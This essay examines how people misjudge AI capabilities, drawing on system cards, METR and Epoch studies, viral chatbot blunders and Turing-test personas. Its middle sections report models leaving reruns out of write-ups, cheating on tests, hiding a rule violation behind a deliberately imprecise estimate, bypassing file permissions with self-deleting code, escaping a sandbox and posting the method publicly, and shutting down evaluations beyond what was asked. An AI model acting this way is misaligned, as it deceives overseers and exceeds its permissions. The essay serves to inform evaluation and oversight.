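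Selection could account for part of the shrinkage, since Anthropic acknowledges that it concentrated on positive claims. Out of 100 equally modest contributions, staff might overrate 10, underrate 10 and judge the other 80 correctly, so that they call only the 10 overrated ones major. Investigators who checked only those 10 would find every claim exaggerated and miss the 10 underrated contributions, even though the staff had no general tendency to exaggerate.

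Anthropic was also defending its conclusion that a recent speed-up in its models' progress did not mean AI had doubled the pace of its research. Doubling that pace would have crossed a threshold in its safety policy. Technical staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, on average. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double overall progress, partly because testing new ideas also takes computing power. In a smaller survey, one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic suspected that the number would fall if it discussed the answers with participants, as it had with the previous model.

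METR, an outside organisation that measures what AI models can do, has since reached a higher estimate. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. The faster period includes months of work with models newer than Mythos Preview, so the estimate does not prove that Anthropic was wrong in April. But anyone who remembers only that the early claims failed under scrutiny could now underestimate how much AI contributes.

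### Write-ups that made failure look like progress

In a test by the research group Epoch AI, the exaggeration came from the models themselves. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a new way of training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after Epoch allowed for slower training and excluded improvements that broke the terms of the task. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

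The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups gave detailed explanations of mechanisms that had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the existing work those mechanisms were based on.

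The write-ups were misleading because of what they left out, though Owen and Bye note that they were not directly untrue. The technical detail also made the methods sound substantial. Epoch's researchers checked every result and found the problems, so nobody seems to have overestimated the models for long, though a manager who read only the write-ups might have.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which was probably in its training data. Its output never mentioned the source. Someone who knew only the score and the model's description could have thought the model had invented the method itself. Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake about Mythos Preview.

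Polished presentation can mislead people about what a model can do, just as missing facts can. In an example from Mythos Preview's system card, a user asked for a tutorial on adapting software to a different kind of computer chip, and the model produced a long web page with interactive figures. Over 38 turns, the user caught four factual errors, including a central argument that did not apply to the systems in use. The user twice asked for fact-checking and still found errors afterwards. One "triple-check" turned up four more, including a function that does not exist. The model could usually correct a claim once the user questioned it, so the quality of the final document depended on the user continuing to question it even though it looked finished.

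Anthropic chose that example to illustrate the model's weaknesses, although it believes the problems are broadly representative. Measuring a failure rate requires examining a whole set of outputs. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports a study of 135 AI-generated papers, 84% of which had integrity defects. Only three of the nine AI agents tested produced any paper that passed the integrity review. The 84% rate applies to those agents on those tasks and does not measure how many readers would have believed the papers.

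### Cheating that passes for skill

A model can cheat on a test, though checking its results against one should still be safer than trusting its write-up. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

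METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
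|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of equal length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The estimated time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first rule, equal to their length under the second, and longer under the third.

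Anyone who saw only which tests Sol passed would have concluded that it could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate Sol, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

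This case involved no tone or persona. A passed test is supposed to be evidence that the work is right, and the cheating falsified that evidence. Mythos Preview did something similar when Anthropic asked it to speed up a training program. It moved the computation outside the timed part of the test, which then measured little more than the time taken to look up a stored answer. Anthropic caught the trick and excluded the result. The trick would have inflated the model's score for writing fast code, but the model also needed some skill to find it, which matters to an overseer who wants to know whether a model could get around a security control.

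### A deliberately imprecise answer

METR took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse misbehavior. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview tried to avoid suspicion. Its instructions for an estimation task forbade it to read certain database records that contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran too broad a search, and the answer appeared in the results. The model did not disclose this. According to the more detailed of two accounts in the system card, it submitted the figure it had seen but widened the margin of uncertainty, reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

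The other account appears to describe the same episode, but in that version the model tried to solve the problem independently and made sure its final answer was not too accurate. In both versions, the model tried to make its answer look less exact than what it knew.

A person who read only the submission would have seen a sensible estimate and margin of error, and would probably have taken it for honest work. The presentation was misleading because the model expressed less confidence than it had. Turing's imaginary machine made arithmetical mistakes for a similar reason. The episode resembles sandbagging, except that the model was hiding that it had broken a rule and was not trying to make a developer underrate its abilities.

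Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity. They found none of the patterns they associate with wrongdoing when the model wrote the search, so the leak was probably an accident. Patterns linked to cheating emerged when the answer appeared, and patterns linked to avoiding suspicion emerged when the model set the margin. Labeling these patterns involves interpretation, but the model's written reasoning supports the same conclusions.

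In another case, the model lacked permission to edit some files and got around this by inserting code into a configuration file. It designed the code to delete itself afterwards and added a comment saying this would keep later file comparisons clean. The explanation was technically plausible, and a reviewer in a hurry might have accepted it.

Anthropic says that such concealment occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. Its automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, and no clear cases with the final version of the model. Like the results of the searches for sandbagging, these rates include only detected cases.

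### A day of testing that missed the worst behaviour

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it with internal tools, and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. It later recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and admitted it had not known how risky those versions were when it first deployed them.

In one incident, a simulated user told the model to escape from a restricted computer and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model succeeded and emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. In another incident, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations across the company, despite specific warnings to be careful.

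Anthropic blames the tests, which could not easily imitate long sessions on networked computers. Mythos Preview's good record may also have contributed. Early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than the previous model, and Anthropic says staff came to give it more access and involve humans less often. The company compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

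Specialists misjudged the model, and their mistake fits the distinction between reliability and reach. They were right that it misbehaved less often but underestimated the damage it could do when it did misbehave. Nothing in the system card suggests that a charming or clumsy manner misled them.

### Blunders that everyone has seen

Most people have no system card to read, and many know AI's failures from screenshots. In 2024, a common example was chatbots miscounting the r's in "strawberry". In early 2026, people shared a question in which someone wants to wash their car and asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Several chatbots recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

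The mistakes look foolish because a child could avoid them, but they probably have different causes. A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters, so "strawberry" may arrive as two or three chunks, and to count the r's the model must work out or recall how each chunk is spelled. The car-wash question resembles ordinary questions about short journeys, for which walking is usually good advice. A model that follows this pattern overlooks that the car has to be at the car wash.

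Neither mistake was a good guide to what the best AI could do at the time. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had found security flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla then fixed. Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours and that no other leading model had completed. The screenshots may have shown different models. Someone who judged the whole field by a free chatbot's worst reply could therefore misjudge both that chatbot and much stronger systems that most people could not use.

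Mythos Preview's system card also lets readers compare a blunder with an impressive result from the same model, or at least from versions of it. A user asked whether Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row. The model said that it does, and invented an explanation for some padding in the user's code. It then reversed itself and said, based on its memory of outdated documentation, that the API would reject the messages. The user asked for a test, and the messages went through.

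Mythos Preview had sounded sure of both answers, though one quick test at the start could have settled the question. Yet it could also find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems. Its ability varied among difficult tasks too, and it failed to complete another simulated attack, on industrial control systems.

A genuine screenshot proves that a chatbot gave a particular answer once. If chatbots write a billion replies a day and one in a million is absurd, people have 1,000 absurd replies to choose from every day. If the rate fell by 90%, they would still have 100, enough to keep a joke going. The supply of funny screenshots is therefore very weak evidence about whether AI is improving. A correct answer to a famous question is also weak evidence, because newer models may have learned it from discussions of the joke.

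The screenshots do not record what their viewers concluded, either, so the experiments on human projection are better evidence of that.

### A persona that excuses mistakes

A suitable persona can make a chatbot's mistakes seem normal. Three programmers in Saint Petersburg began developing the chatbot Eugene Goostman in 2001. They presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which encouraged people to forgive its bad grammar and gaps in knowledge. At a contest in June 2014, 33% of the judges thought it was human, and the organiser announced that it had passed the Turing test.

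The announcement was based on Turing's forecast that, by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast was separate from his criterion for passing the test. The contest was still evidence that a weak program could persuade a substantial minority of judges that it was human.

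Presenting a chatbot as a 13-year-old boy writing in a second language could make its poor replies less likely to give it away. Suppose a weak chatbot writes ignorant, ungrammatical replies 60% of the time, an adult native speaker 5% of the time, and such a boy 40% of the time. A judge who starts at even odds and reads one of these replies should put the chance that the writer is human at about 8% (0.05/0.65) if they expect an adult, but 40% (0.40/1.00) if they expect the boy.

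Such a persona could also hide a strong system's ability, as it did when language models played young children. The 2014 contest cannot show how much the persona contributed, because the judges did not talk to a version of Goostman without it.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) compared models with and without a humanlike persona. Interrogators had to decide which of two conversation partners was human. When GPT-4.5 was prompted to adopt the persona, they picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B also passed with such a prompt, but neither model passed reliably without one. Interrogators picked ELIZA only 23% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they could recognise a crude program.

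In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, participants judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games when it used its best prompt, compared with 66% for real people. *Who are you?* also describes a much larger game, in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model that had a persona. Players correctly identified the model in only 60% of the games they played with one. Unlike single cases, these figures measure how often people were mistaken, though only in short conversations with strangers.

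Seeming human did not make GPT-4.5 better at other tasks, such as mathematics. But the persona prompt did elicit its ability to impersonate a person. An evaluator who tested GPT-4.5 only as an ordinary assistant would have underestimated its ability to pose as a person in a fraud. Jones and Bergen add that developers could train a model to behave this way without the prompt.
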